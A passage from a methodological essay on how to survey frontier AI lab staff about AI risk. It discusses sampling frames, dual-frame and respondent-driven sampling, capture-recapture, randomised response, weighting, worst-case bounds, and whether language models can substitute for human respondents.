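In a group of six to nine people, one changed answer moves a percentage by 11 to 17 points. Publishing separate results for such a group would reveal almost nothing about lab staff in general, and it could let colleagues or employers guess who said what.

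The groups are small partly because people in industry are less likely to reply. They responded at about 40% of the rate of everyone else in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, and at roughly 60% in ESPAI 2023. Staff of the top labs joined LEAP at about 40% of the others' rate. These surveys differed in length, subject and payment, so one badly written invitation is unlikely to explain the low response.

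Sending more invitations would help, but organisers would need to send hundreds or thousands. A margin of error of ten points requires about 96 respondents. At the 12% response rate that Uuk and colleagues got from industry, that would take about 800 invitations to lab staff. At the 3.5% rate for LEAP's industry list, it would take more than 2,700, over a thousand more than the number of people on that list.

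At GovAI's response rate of 55%, about 175 invitations would be enough. But GovAI surveyed a small field where many invitees knew the organisers or their work. Few organisers know 175 people at frontier labs, and the people they do know are likely to work on safety or policy. Personal contact can bring in more responses from the labs, but it may not improve how well those responses represent the engineers who train the models.

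## How could a survey reach lab staff without a public list?

Researchers have for decades surveyed groups that have no membership list, such as drug users and jazz musicians. Their methods could recruit more lab staff than personal contacts have, but all of these methods depend on assumptions that may not hold in a secretive company with close-knit teams.

### Deciding whom to count

Organisers first have to decide which companies and jobs count, whether to include former staff, and on what date someone must have been employed. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" show how much these choices matter. The list, as saved by akrolsmir on 28 July 2026, includes people who work on pretraining, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Many signatories give no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe almost any engineer or scientist. The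 191 from Google mostly appear under the parent company, so it is often unclear who works at Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon is listed under Anthropic and Jasmine Wang under OpenAI, but both have since left.

A survey could define lab staff as everyone who, on 1 December 2026, was spending at least half their working time training, testing, securing or running general-purpose models at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, as an employee or a contractor. Former staff are better treated as a separate group because they can often speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date.

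Job titles rarely settle who fits such a definition, so organisers usually ask people what they do. *Changing the Beat* (Jeffri, 2003), a study of American jazz musicians, counted anyone who answered yes to "Do you ever play or sing jazz music?" *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) asked US government employees what share of their time they spent on science and excluded those who answered zero. A lab survey could ask staff how many hours they had spent on each kind of work in the past month.

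### Where the names could come from

No single public source covers this population, and the sources fail in different ways.

| Source | Whom it finds | Whom it misses | What organisers must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor names in system cards and technical reports | People who worked on a particular model, including engineers who write no papers | Staff at companies that print no names, and people on unreleased models | Whether the person did technical work and is still there |
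| Preprints | Researchers who publish outside the main conferences | Most engineers, data staff and security staff | Current employer |
| Professional-network profiles | People in any job, including recent recruits | People with no profile or a vague one | Whether the job is real, current and technical |
| Public code repositories | Engineers who contribute to open software | Anyone whose code stays inside the company | Real name and employer |
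| A roster from the employer | Nearly all employees | Contractors, if the company leaves them out | Whether the company removed anyone |

Professional networking sites reach the most people but also include many who aren't lab staff. LinkedIn's count for OpenAI was more than twice the number of employees reported elsewhere. The contributor lists that companies publish for their models are more selective, and the Forecasting Research Institute has already used them to find people for its panel. But these lists go out of date with each new model, and a company can stop publishing them at any time.

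Goldman and colleagues similarly had to combine sources for their 2018 survey of 16 federal agencies. They took some email addresses from online staff directories and obtained others through freedom-of-information requests. The Environmental Protection Agency had removed its directory and did not respond to their request within six months, so they used a copy that volunteers had saved a year earlier. Because the copy had no job titles, they invited everyone in the relevant divisions, knowing that many would not be scientists. Their final list had 63,248 addresses, of which 1,843 did not work.

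An AI company has no duty to answer such requests, so a list of its staff would probably have larger gaps. These gaps may also distort results in unpredictable ways. *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Salganik and Heckathorn, 2004) compared musicians on a union's membership list with estimates for all jazz musicians in the same city. In San Francisco, women made up 22% of the union sample but an estimated 11% of all jazz musicians. The New York union sample instead underrepresented women, at 16% compared with an estimated 24% overall.

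### Sampling from two lists at once

To describe both published authors and lab staff, organisers could keep the publication frame and add a lab list. Statisticians call this a dual-frame survey. *Calibration estimation in dual frame surveys* (2013) describes the standard approach, in which organisers draw a separate random sample from each list and group respondents by whether they are on the publication list only, the lab list only, or both.

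People on both lists have two chances of selection, so they count too heavily if organisers simply add the samples together. In 1962 the statistician H. O. Hartley proposed splitting their weight between the two samples:

estimated total = first list only + η × (both, from the first sample) + (1 − η) × (both, from the second sample) + second list only

Each term is an estimated number of people in the population, and η is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

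Suppose an author list has 10,000 people and a lab list has 4,000, with 1,000 people on both. The population is then 13,000. Organisers invite one in ten people from the author list and one in four from the lab list. They ask whether the chance of extinction from AI is at least 10%, and everyone invited answers.

| Group | People | Respondents | Answer yes | Each stands for | Estimated yes in population |
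|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author list only | 9,000 | 900 | 360 | 10 | 3,600 |
| Both, from the author sample | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| Both, from the lab sample | the same 1,000 | 250 | 175 | 4 | 700 |
| Lab list only | 3,000 | 750 | 375 | 4 | 1,500 |

With η at one half, Hartley's estimate is 3,600 + 350 + 350 + 1,500 = 5,800 people, or 44.6% of 13,000. Ignoring the overlap would give 6,500 people out of an apparent population of 14,000, or 46.4%. Pooling the 2,000 answers without weights would be worse still, at 49%, because lab staff were much more likely to be invited.

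Any fixed η gives an unbiased estimate if the samples are random and everyone answers. The estimate is more precise when the sample with more people from the overlap gets more of the weight, so an η of about 0.3 would be better in this example. Organisers need to know whether each respondent is on both lists, which they could record as a single mark on the invitation. *Large Sample Theory for Merged Data from Multiple Sources* (2018) explains that they don't need to find out whether the same person answered twice.

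The method assumes that the two lists together cover the whole population. An engineer who has no papers and isn't named in any system card would still be missing, and Hartley's formula cannot correct for that.

### Letting staff recruit one another

Colleagues could pass a survey on to that engineer, who appears on no list. But with ordinary chain referral, in which respondents recruit people they know, organisers have no sound way to generalise from the results. *Respondent-Driven Sampling: A New Approach to the Study of Hidden Populations* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced a stricter version for hidden populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members could be harmed by admitting that they belong. Lab staff only partly fit this description, since most can safely say where they work, though they may not feel safe giving their opinion of their employer.

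The organisers begin with a few chosen participants, called seeds. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) gives the usual number as 5 to 15. Each seed receives a few coupons, usually three, to pass to other members of the population. Recruits who take part get coupons of their own, and recruitment continues until the sample is large enough. The limit on coupons keeps a few very sociable people from recruiting most of the sample.

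Sociable people are still more likely to receive a coupon, so organisers ask everyone how many members of the population they know and give less weight to those who know many. In the estimator from *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* (Volz and Heckathorn, 2008), each person's weight is one divided by their number of contacts:

estimated share = sum of 1/contacts for people with the trait ÷ sum of 1/contacts for everyone

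Consider a sample of two worried respondents who each know 40 colleagues and two unworried ones who each know 10. Half the sample is worried, but weighting each respondent by the inverse of the number of colleagues they know gives an estimate of (2/40) ÷ (2/40 + 2/10), or 20%.

This adjustment can matter a lot. Salganik and Heckathorn report that among San Francisco's jazz musicians, 82% of the union sample had received radio airplay, compared with 49% of the raw chain-referral sample and 31% after weighting. The weighted figure is also only an estimate, but both a union list and word of mouth would plausibly over-represent successful musicians.

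Salganik and Heckathorn proved that, under certain conditions, the choice of seeds stops mattering as the sample grows. In their simulations, estimates from samples of 500 typically averaged within half a percentage point of the truth, even when they chose the seeds incorrectly. But *Respondent-Driven Sampling: An Assessment of Current Methodology* (Gile and Handcock, 2009) found much larger errors when people with the same trait clustered together. Stronger clustering multiplied the variance by 3.5 and greatly increased the bias from badly chosen seeds.

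Lab staff probably cluster by specialty, with safety researchers working mostly with each other and pretraining engineers doing the same. An organiser from the safety community would most easily find seeds on safety teams, and the coupons might take many rounds to reach the people who run the computing infrastructure. The coupons might never pass from one company to another, although the method assumes that a chain of acquaintances connects everyone.

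The contact question would also be hard to answer accurately. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) covered 53 samples and found that reports became imprecise among people with more than 15 contacts. Someone at a company with thousands of employees might report knowing 50 colleagues or 300, depending on what "know" means, and the weight given to their answers would change sixfold. Organisers could instead ask people how many colleagues they had talked to in the past week and would feel comfortable inviting.

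Even when recruitment works, the estimates are less precise than those from a simple random sample of the same size. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* reports a study that simulated the method on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users. The variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. A margin of error of ten points would therefore require roughly 480 to 960 people instead of 96. If OpenAI has 2,250 technical staff, as the middle estimate above assumed, that is roughly a fifth to two-fifths of them. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) found that the usual formulas greatly understate the variance, so organisers may not notice the problem.

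Fear can sharply slow recruitment. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* reports that 455 of the 1,706 coupons issued were returned. Recruitment slowed sharply after police arrested local activists, recovered, and fell again after a second round of arrests, even though the team had added six seeds to the original eight. Losing a job is far less serious than being arrested, but a widely reported firing during a survey of lab staff could have a similar effect. Anyone who passes on a coupon also learns that a colleague may take part, and the employer might learn this too if the coupon is sent through the company's messaging system.

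### Estimating how many staff the lists miss

Two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of how many people are on neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. Researchers now use it for human populations too, including deaths in the Gaza conflict in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026). With two lists, the simplest estimate is:

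population = number on first list × number on second list ÷ number on both

If system cards name 800 of a lab's technical staff, conference papers identify 300, and 120 people appear in both, the lab has an estimated 800 × 300 ÷ 120 = 2,000 technical staff. The system cards include 40% of the people found through papers, so they probably include 40% of all the lab's technical staff.

This fails when people on one list are especially likely to be on the other, which statisticians call positive dependence. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes this as a common problem in public health. Estimates of lab staff would probably have the same problem, because a prominent researcher is more likely than a data engineer to appear both in a paper and among a model's named contributors.

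Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 1,000 engineers. System cards name 60% of the researchers and 20% of the engineers, while papers identify 40% of the researchers and 2% of the engineers. The two lists then contain 800 and 420 people, with 244 on both, and the formula estimates about 1,377 staff instead of the actual 2,000.

Separate estimates for the two jobs would each give the correct answer, 1,000. But the estimate for engineers would depend on an overlap of only four people, so one missed match would raise it to 1,333. Organisers would also need to know everyone's job, which isn't clear from a title such as "Member of Technical Staff".

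A better second list would help more. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) points out that uneven visibility causes no bias if it affects only one of two otherwise independent lists. If system cards had named 40% of both groups in the example, the estimate would have been exactly 2,000, no matter how few engineers wrote papers. Organisers should therefore look for a list that people join for reasons unrelated to publishing.

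Other errors make the estimate too high. The method assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the two lists, but someone who published in 2025 and resigned the next spring cannot appear in a system card that autumn, so the overlap is too small. The overlap is also too small if organisers fail to notice that two versions of a name belong to the same person. These errors could partly cancel the effect of positive dependence, but organisers cannot assume that they will.

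Jeffri used the method to count jazz musicians. Union records and a survey suggested that 7,360 union members in the New York area played jazz. A respondent-driven sample suggested that 22.3% of all the area's jazz musicians belonged to the union, so Jeffri estimated the total at 7,360 ÷ 0.223, or about 33,000. For the San Francisco area, the union share was 8.1% and the estimated total was about 18,700.

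Salganik and Heckathorn later published different union shares for the two cities, apparently from the same interviews. Their figure of 25.4% for New York would lower the estimate there to about 29,000. Their figure of 4.0% for San Francisco would double the estimate there to about 37,700. An estimate of a lab's workforce could be just as unstable if few respondents were on the other list.

### Making it safe to answer

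Finding staff is of little use if they won't answer or won't be candid. Only 13 staff of frontier labs signed a 2024 letter warning about AI, six of them anonymously, and the signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns, The Hill reported.

Surveys about research fraud face a similar difficulty, since honest answers could end a career. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed academics across the Netherlands through an outside polling company, Kantar Public. Kantar sent the invitations and collected the answers, so the researchers never handled respondents' addresses. It did not store respondents' IP addresses, and it gave the researchers only an anonymised file.

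An outside host costs money, and staff have to trust it. Once the host deletes identities, organisers can't look up how respondents differ from non-respondents, which AI Impacts did, or survey the same people again a year later. They can keep some of this ability if the host records a few broad facts before deleting the names, such as whether someone was on the publication list.

Organisers must still check that respondents are lab staff and answer only once. Goldman and colleagues gave each invited person a unique access code, and the software removed the code, email address and location data when the person finished. They also encouraged people to respond on their own time and equipment. Because some might distrust an online form, they offered a paper version and a telephone interview, but only 33 of 4,211 respondents chose either.

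That approach requires a list of people to send codes to. For staff who come through referrals, a third party could check a work badge and then issue a code using a blind signature, a cryptographic method of signing something without seeing it. The survey host could tell that the code was genuine, but neither the host nor the third party could connect it to a name. However, nobody could tell if an employee had given the code to someone else.

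The most sensitive questions may need *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each respondent secretly uses a chance device, such as a die, to decide whether to answer a statement or its opposite. One statement might be "My lab has released a model that I thought needed more safety testing." A yes then reveals little about any one person, but organisers know the odds and can work out the overall share. *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* gives the formula:

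P(yes) = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Here *p* is the chance of getting the original statement and π is the share of people for whom it is true. Solving for π gives:

π = (P(yes) − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 75% and 40% of respondents say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 30%.

The randomness makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 randomly chosen respondents and a true share of 30%, a direct question has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 14 for Warner's method. Warner's method would need more than four times as many respondents to match the direct question's precision. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes a version in which some respondents get a harmless question instead of the opposite statement. If half of people would say yes to the harmless question, and a quarter of respondents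 got it, the margin would be about 9 points.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues got a less precise estimate with randomised response than with a direct question. They used randomised response for data fabrication and estimated that 4.3% of researchers had done it, with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 5.7%. They asked directly about inadequate research design, a less sensitive fault, and the estimate was also 4.3%, with an interval from 3.9% to 4.9%. They limited randomised response to the two most serious kinds of misconduct, partly because it takes longer to answer.

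*Research Misconduct*, a study of medical students in Iran, points out that randomised response works only if people follow the instructions and answer truthfully. Lab engineers may be hard to convince that the method protects them. *The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions* describes a study of steroid use among Dutch athletes that used on-screen dice, and an engineer might well suspect the software of recording the roll. It would be safer to have respondents use a physical coin or die at home. Questions about AI progress forecasts probably don't need this protection.

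Published results can also identify people. Suppose 40 people at a lab answer and 30% of them (12 people) say that its safeguards are inadequate. If the organisers also report that 25% of the 36 respondents outside the safety team (nine people) said so, readers can work out that three of the four safety researchers did too. Organisers can set a minimum group size, such as ten, and withhold any figure that would let readers calculate the result for a smaller group. They would then often lose the comparison between safety staff and engineers at the same lab, which is among the most useful results the survey could produce.

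### With or without the employer's consent

A willing employer could supply a nearly complete list. For *Researchers' perceptions of research misbehaviours*, universities and medical centres in Amsterdam shared the contact details of 7,548 researchers under a formal agreement. With such a list, organisers can calculate a true response rate and draw a random sample, so they would have little need for referrals or capture–recapture.

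Staff might be less candid if they knew their employer had helped with the survey. Gopalakrishna and colleagues could check for this because only eight of the 22 Dutch institutions supported their survey. The researchers collected addresses for the rest from public sources. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of admitting to at least one frequent questionable practice were 7% lower at the supporting institutions, with a 95% interval from 17% lower to 3% higher. So the employer's help seems to have made little difference. But these were universities, where researchers usually publish freely, and the questions were about researchers' own conduct rather than their employer's secrets.

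The lack of consent made it harder to tell who had answered. At the supporting institutions, 21% of researchers responded. Gopalakrishna and colleagues could not calculate a reliable response rate for the other institutions because they didn't know how many of the collected addresses belonged to eligible people.

Goldman and colleagues notified the federal agencies but did not depend on their permission. Only 6.7% of those invited responded, with rates at individual agencies ranging from 2% to 19%, and some officials told their staff not to answer. A lab could give its staff the same instruction in one message to all employees. Goldman and colleagues received critical answers that an agency might never have published, but they warned that the results were not representative.

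Researchers can survey people without holding their addresses if a third party sends the invitations. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* used this method, usually through an organisation of doctoral candidates within the university, and eight of the ten universities approached took part. Few labs are likely to have an equivalent body that is independent of management.

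If a lab does consent, the terms matter as much as the roster. The lab could send its roster directly to the outside host, confirm in writing that answering does not breach confidentiality rules, and give up any right to see individual answers, change the questions or block publication. Organisers could check the roster by looking for a random selection of people named in the lab's system cards.

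Labs that expect embarrassing answers are the least likely to agree, so surveying only consenting labs could make the industry look better than it is. Organisers could use rosters at the labs that agree and public lists at those that refuse. At the consenting labs, they could compare the answers of staff who appear on the public lists with the answers of staff who don't, which would give the first direct measure of how much the lists distort the results.

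## Can statistics correct for missing lab staff?

Nobody has yet surveyed a large random sample of lab staff, so organisers can only adjust the answers they already have. The usual adjustment is weighting, which polling companies use to make a sample match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting helps only if some people from the under-represented group took part and they resemble the colleagues who did not.

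### Six people counted as thirteen

Uuk and colleagues published the figures needed to try this on their survey of ways to reduce AI risks. People in industry made up 17.2% of the 303 experts on their invitation list but only 7.9% of the 76 respondents, which is six people. For the respondents to match the list, about 13 of them should have worked in industry. The weight for each group is:

weight = group's share of the invitation list ÷ group's share of the respondents

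Each of the six people in industry therefore counts as about 2.2 people (17.2 ÷ 7.9), and each of the other 70 counts as about 0.9 (82.8 ÷ 92.1). If three of the six and 56 of the other 70 agreed that a measure would work, weighting would lower overall agreement from 78% to 75%.

Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it then depends more heavily on a few people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced a formula for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

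effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For this survey, the effective sample size is 76² ÷ 85, or about 68, so balancing the sample by weighting loses the equivalent of eight respondents. The figure of 68 applies only to the overall result. The industry result still comes from six people, and because they all have the same weight, weighting doesn't change their average. If one of them answered differently, the industry result would still move by 17 points, and the overall result would move by 2.9 points, up from 1.3 without weighting.

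The weighted sample also matches only the invitation list. Uuk and colleagues compiled that list partly from recommendations and their own professional networks, so its 17.2% industry share may be far from industry's share of all experts. If the true share were 40%, each of the six industry respondents would have to count as about five people, and the effective sample size would fall to 31.

Weighting can make a result worse. Suppose a population is 20% industry and 80% academia, and 40% of each group is worried about AI. Only 10% of a survey's respondents come from industry, and they include too many safety researchers, so 60% of them say they are worried, compared with 40% of the academic respondents. The unweighted survey gives 42%, two points too high. Weighting industry up to its true 20% share gives 44%, which doubles the error. This could easily happen with lab staff, since safety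 researchers are probably easier to find and more willing to respond than their colleagues. Murphy and colleagues doubled the influence of top-lab staff in LEAP, which helps only if the staff who joined think like those who declined.

### Matching several traits at once

Uuk and colleagues' respondents differed from the invitation list in other ways too. Senior people made up 33% of those invited but 25% of those who answered, and the share of US residents fell from 54% to 41%. Correcting for industry alone could leave these gaps in place or widen them.

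Post-stratification deals with several traits together. The organiser divides the population into cells, such as senior academics in the United States who study AI safety, and averages the answers within each one. The estimate for the whole population is:

sum over all cells of (cell's share of the population × cell's average answer)

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Uuk and colleagues recorded four professional fields, five areas of expertise, three levels of seniority and four regions of residence for 76 people. These categories combine into 240 cells, most of which must be empty.

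Political scientists often handle this with a statistical model that predicts the average answer in each cell, including cells with few or no respondents, but they still need to know how many people belong in each cell. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, addresses the common case in which a census reports age by sex and sex by education but not all three together. Researchers usually fill the gap with an assumption, for example that age and education are unrelated. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that fit the published tables. For a set of Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to tell areas of high and low support apart.

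The same uncertainty would affect a survey of AI experts. Suppose an organiser somehow knows that lab staff make up 20% of experts and that safety researchers also make up 20%, but not how many people are both. The organiser also knows exactly what share of each group is worried:

| | Safety researchers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| At a frontier lab | 90% | 40% |
| Elsewhere | 60% | 40% |

The share of all experts who are worried is 44% if no safety researchers work at labs and 50% if all of them do. Real survey organisers know much less, since they don't even have the separate totals.

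### When nobody from a group answered

The weight for a group is its share of the population divided by its share of the respondents. If no lab staff answered, the calculation divides by zero. Giving other industry respondents more weight would only amplify the views of people who work elsewhere.

A statistical model will produce an estimate even for a group with no respondents. In the table above, safety researchers outside the labs are 20 points more worried than everyone else outside. If the survey had reached the labs' safety researchers but none of their engineers, a simple model might apply the same 20-point gap inside the labs. It would then estimate the engineers' figure at 70%, when the true figure in the example is 40%. This estimate would look like any other, even though no engineers had answered the survey.

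A more honest approach is to report the full range of possible results. If *m* is the missing group's share of the population and *C* is the percentage of everyone else who gave an answer, the population figure must lie between these limits:

lowest = (1 − *m*) × *C*

highest = (1 − *m*) × *C* + *m*

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing people would have given the answer, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. These are the extreme cases of the coverage-bias identity, and the gap between the limits always equals the missing group's share of the population.

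In ESPAI 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered a version of the extinction question gave at least a 10% chance, according to Portfolio.hu. Suppose for now that these respondents represent every author on the list and that lab staff are entirely missing. If lab staff make up 10% of the population, the true figure lies between 45.9% and 55.9%. If they make up 30%, it lies between 35.7% and 65.7%.

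Which share is more realistic depends mostly on who else the population includes. ESPAI's 2024 list had about 15,300 eligible authors. If the frontier labs had 7,000 technical staff and none were on the list, they would be 31% of the combined group. The same 7,000 would be only 4% of a population that also included the 165,226 people O'Donovan and colleagues identified as having written online AI papers, although ESPAI's list would then be missing most of those people too.

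Portfolio.hu gives a mean of 18.2% for the extinction question, but with 30% of the population missing, the true mean could be anywhere from 13% to 43%. The median is less sensitive to the missing answers and would lie between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the recorded ones. About a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and 26% answered 25% or more, so the population median would be at least 1% and below 25%.

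### Nonresponse widens the range much further

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If nothing is known about the other 90%, the same formulas put the figure for the whole list between 5.1% and 95.1%. Adding lab staff as a missing tenth of the population widens that range only slightly, to between 4.6% and 95.6%.

Election polls have the same problem. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a summer 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% preferred Trump, with an ordinary margin of error of 2.5 points.

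Dominitz and Manski calculated a "total margin of error" that also includes the worst bias nonresponse could cause. With no assumptions about nonrespondents, their estimate for Trump was 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. They also show that weighting by age, race or education can narrow such a range only when combined with some assumption about how nonrespondents in each group would have answered.

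William Cochran used these limits for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). At the other extreme, organisers can assume that the missing people would have answered just like the respondents. This gives a single number, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that "the cost in credibility may be high". Most useful assumptions lie between these extremes.

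For the poll, Dominitz and Manski tried assuming that nonrespondents were between zero and ten points less likely than respondents to prefer Trump. Under this fairly modest assumption, the total margin of error fell from 49.3 points to 5.1, and the estimate for Trump became 49.5%, which removed his lead.

We can do the same for ESPAI's 51%, the share of respondents who gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. In the table below, "within 10 points" means that between 41% and 61% of nonrespondents would have done so. Lab staff are again entirely missing from the list.

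| Nonrespondents | Lab staff | Range if lab staff are 10% of the population | Range if they are 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could answer anything | Could answer anything | 5–96% | 4–97% |
| Within 10 points of respondents | Could answer anything | 38–64% | 29–72% |
| Within 10 points | Within 20 points of respondents | 41–61% | 39–63% |
| Same as respondents | Could answer anything | 46–56% | 36–66% |
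| Same as respondents | Within 20 points | 49–53% | 45–57% |

Without any assumptions, nonresponse adds far more uncertainty than missing lab staff. If nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points, nonresponse adds about 18 points of uncertainty, and which problem is larger depends on how many lab staff there are. If nothing is known about how lab staff would answer, their absence adds less uncertainty than nonresponse if they are 10% of the population, and more if they are 30%.

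AI Impacts' checks for nonresponse bias give the 10-point limit some support, but it is still a judgement. The 20-point limit for lab staff has less support, because no good survey has measured what they think.

Knowing which way lab staff differ from respondents would also help. If lab staff were at least as worried as the respondents, the third row would become 43–61% or 45–63%, but there is no good evidence that they are. It is more reasonable to assume that lab staff would give earlier dates for when AI will match people, so an organiser could at least say that the published date is probably too late.

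Every range in the table includes figures below 50%, so none of these assumptions is enough to show that half of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. But in every row except the first, at least 29% of them do.

Worst cases can also make surveys look less useful than they are. Election polls with very low response rates usually miss by a few points, not 49. But pollsters learn after each election how wrong they were and can improve their methods, while nobody ever learns what all AI experts thought.

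### Should every expert count equally?

Weighting and worst-case ranges are both ways to estimate the result of surveying every expert and counting each one equally. That is the right target for learning what experts believe, but less clearly so for predicting what will happen, because some experts probably forecast better than others.

Even if every respondent counts equally, organisers still have to make choices, such as ESPAI's decision to average the respondents' probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median and combined the question about tasks with the one about occupations. This gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, compared with the published dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

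Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, but was much more confident that surveys should show how far respondents disagree. In the combined results, the median chance of full automation by 2048 was 20%, while the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%. When respondents gave the chance that all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of answers was near zero and another was near certainty, so an average falls between them, where there are few answers.

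Reporting each group's results separately avoids some of these choices. LEAP does this for experts, superforecasters and the general public. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%, according to Portfolio.hu. An average of 14% would describe neither group. Readers can also weight the separate results as they see fit.

Separate results for lab staff would be especially useful because people disagree about how much lab staff know and how far to trust them. But most surveys include too few lab staff to report their results separately.

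Performance weighting instead gives more weight to people who have shown that they can judge uncertain quantities well. Researchers have used the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, for subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of lying below each one.

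The organisers then count where the true answers fell. A well-calibrated expert's answers should fall outside the range about 10% of the time, split equally between the two ends. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. Experts also receive an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrow, and the two scores give the weight:

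weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions by giving a range. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the range, four fall in its lower part, five in its upper part and none above it, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second expert is overconfident, with three true answers below the range, two in its lower part, two in its upper part and three above it, which gives a score of about 0.002. If their information scores are equal, the first expert gets nearly 400 times as much weight as the second. In a large survey, this method could make the result depend on a handful of people.

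Organisers could write good test questions about next year's benchmark scores or the revenue of AI companies. Someone could also score the anonymised ESPAI answers against tasks that AI has since completed. But each respondent saw only a few of the 39 tasks, so luck would account for much of any individual's score. Scores based on recent years would also favour people who always expect fast progress.

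No test question closely resembles one about extinction, so performance weighting is most useful for forecasts of AI capabilities over the next few years. If lab staff do know more about these capabilities, the weighting would increase their influence without anyone having to decide in advance that they deserve it, but it can only do so for staff who take part.

### Can language models stand in for missing staff?

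Some researchers have tried replacing survey respondents with language models, which can answer a questionnaire for very little money. To make up for the lab staff missing from ESPAI, an organiser might ask a model to answer as a pretraining engineer at OpenAI, then repeat the request a thousand times with different ages and jobs.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general extinction question. The models gave their own estimates rather than answering as researchers.

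| | 241 language models, 2026 | 1,321 researchers, ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Part of the difference arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered once. Going by the study's figures on how consistent the models were, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only about a quarter of the spread among researchers.

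The choice of model also affects the result. Estimates rose from about 7% for a typical very cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles a lab engineer.

The models are also unlikely to have reached their answers independently. Surveys, polls, researchers or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect both developers' training choices and the training data, including published expert surveys. Adding such answers to ESPAI could therefore count some of its earlier results twice.

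Asking models to play particular experts has not worked well either. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six models each simulate six real cybersecurity professionals, using details such as their job, experience and industry. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones and leaned towards the middle of the scale. Giarimpampa and colleagues concluded that models can help test a questionnaire or suggest hypotheses but should not replace experts. The study included only six professionals, and it used models such as GPT-4o that are now well out of date, so current models may do better.

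Even a model that was better at role-playing lab staff would have no access to opinions that nobody has recorded. Public statements by lab staff come disproportionately from leaders, safety researchers and people who have resigned, so a model that learned from these statements would probably have the same coverage bias as the surveys. A fair test would compare models' predictions with answers that the organisers had collected from real lab staff but not yet published, so anyone able to run it would already have at least some of the missing data.

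Simulated answers could also create false precision. If an organiser generated a million of them, the usual margin of error would shrink almost to zero, but readers would know no more about the real views of lab staff.

### What a survey report should disclose

Readers can judge most of these problems if organisers publish enough detail. AI Impacts criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for not being transparent about how they chose their survey population, apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires, and reporting no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, also excluded many responses in 2024 but explained why.

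A good report on a survey of AI experts would include:

- the population it claims to describe, the exact rule for the sampling frame, and any personal or professional ties between the organisers and the people they chose;
- the dates when people answered, and the number of people listed, invited, starting, finishing and excluded, with the reasons for exclusion;
- how many lab staff the organisers invited and how many answered, how they identified them, and what kinds of work those people do, as long as the groups are large enough to protect individuals;
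- the results before and after weighting, the source of the population shares, the largest weight and the effective sample size;
- the range of possible results under stated assumptions about nonrespondents and people missing from the list;
- the full wording of each question, the spread of answers and the method of combining them;
- any answers from language models, reported separately from those of people.
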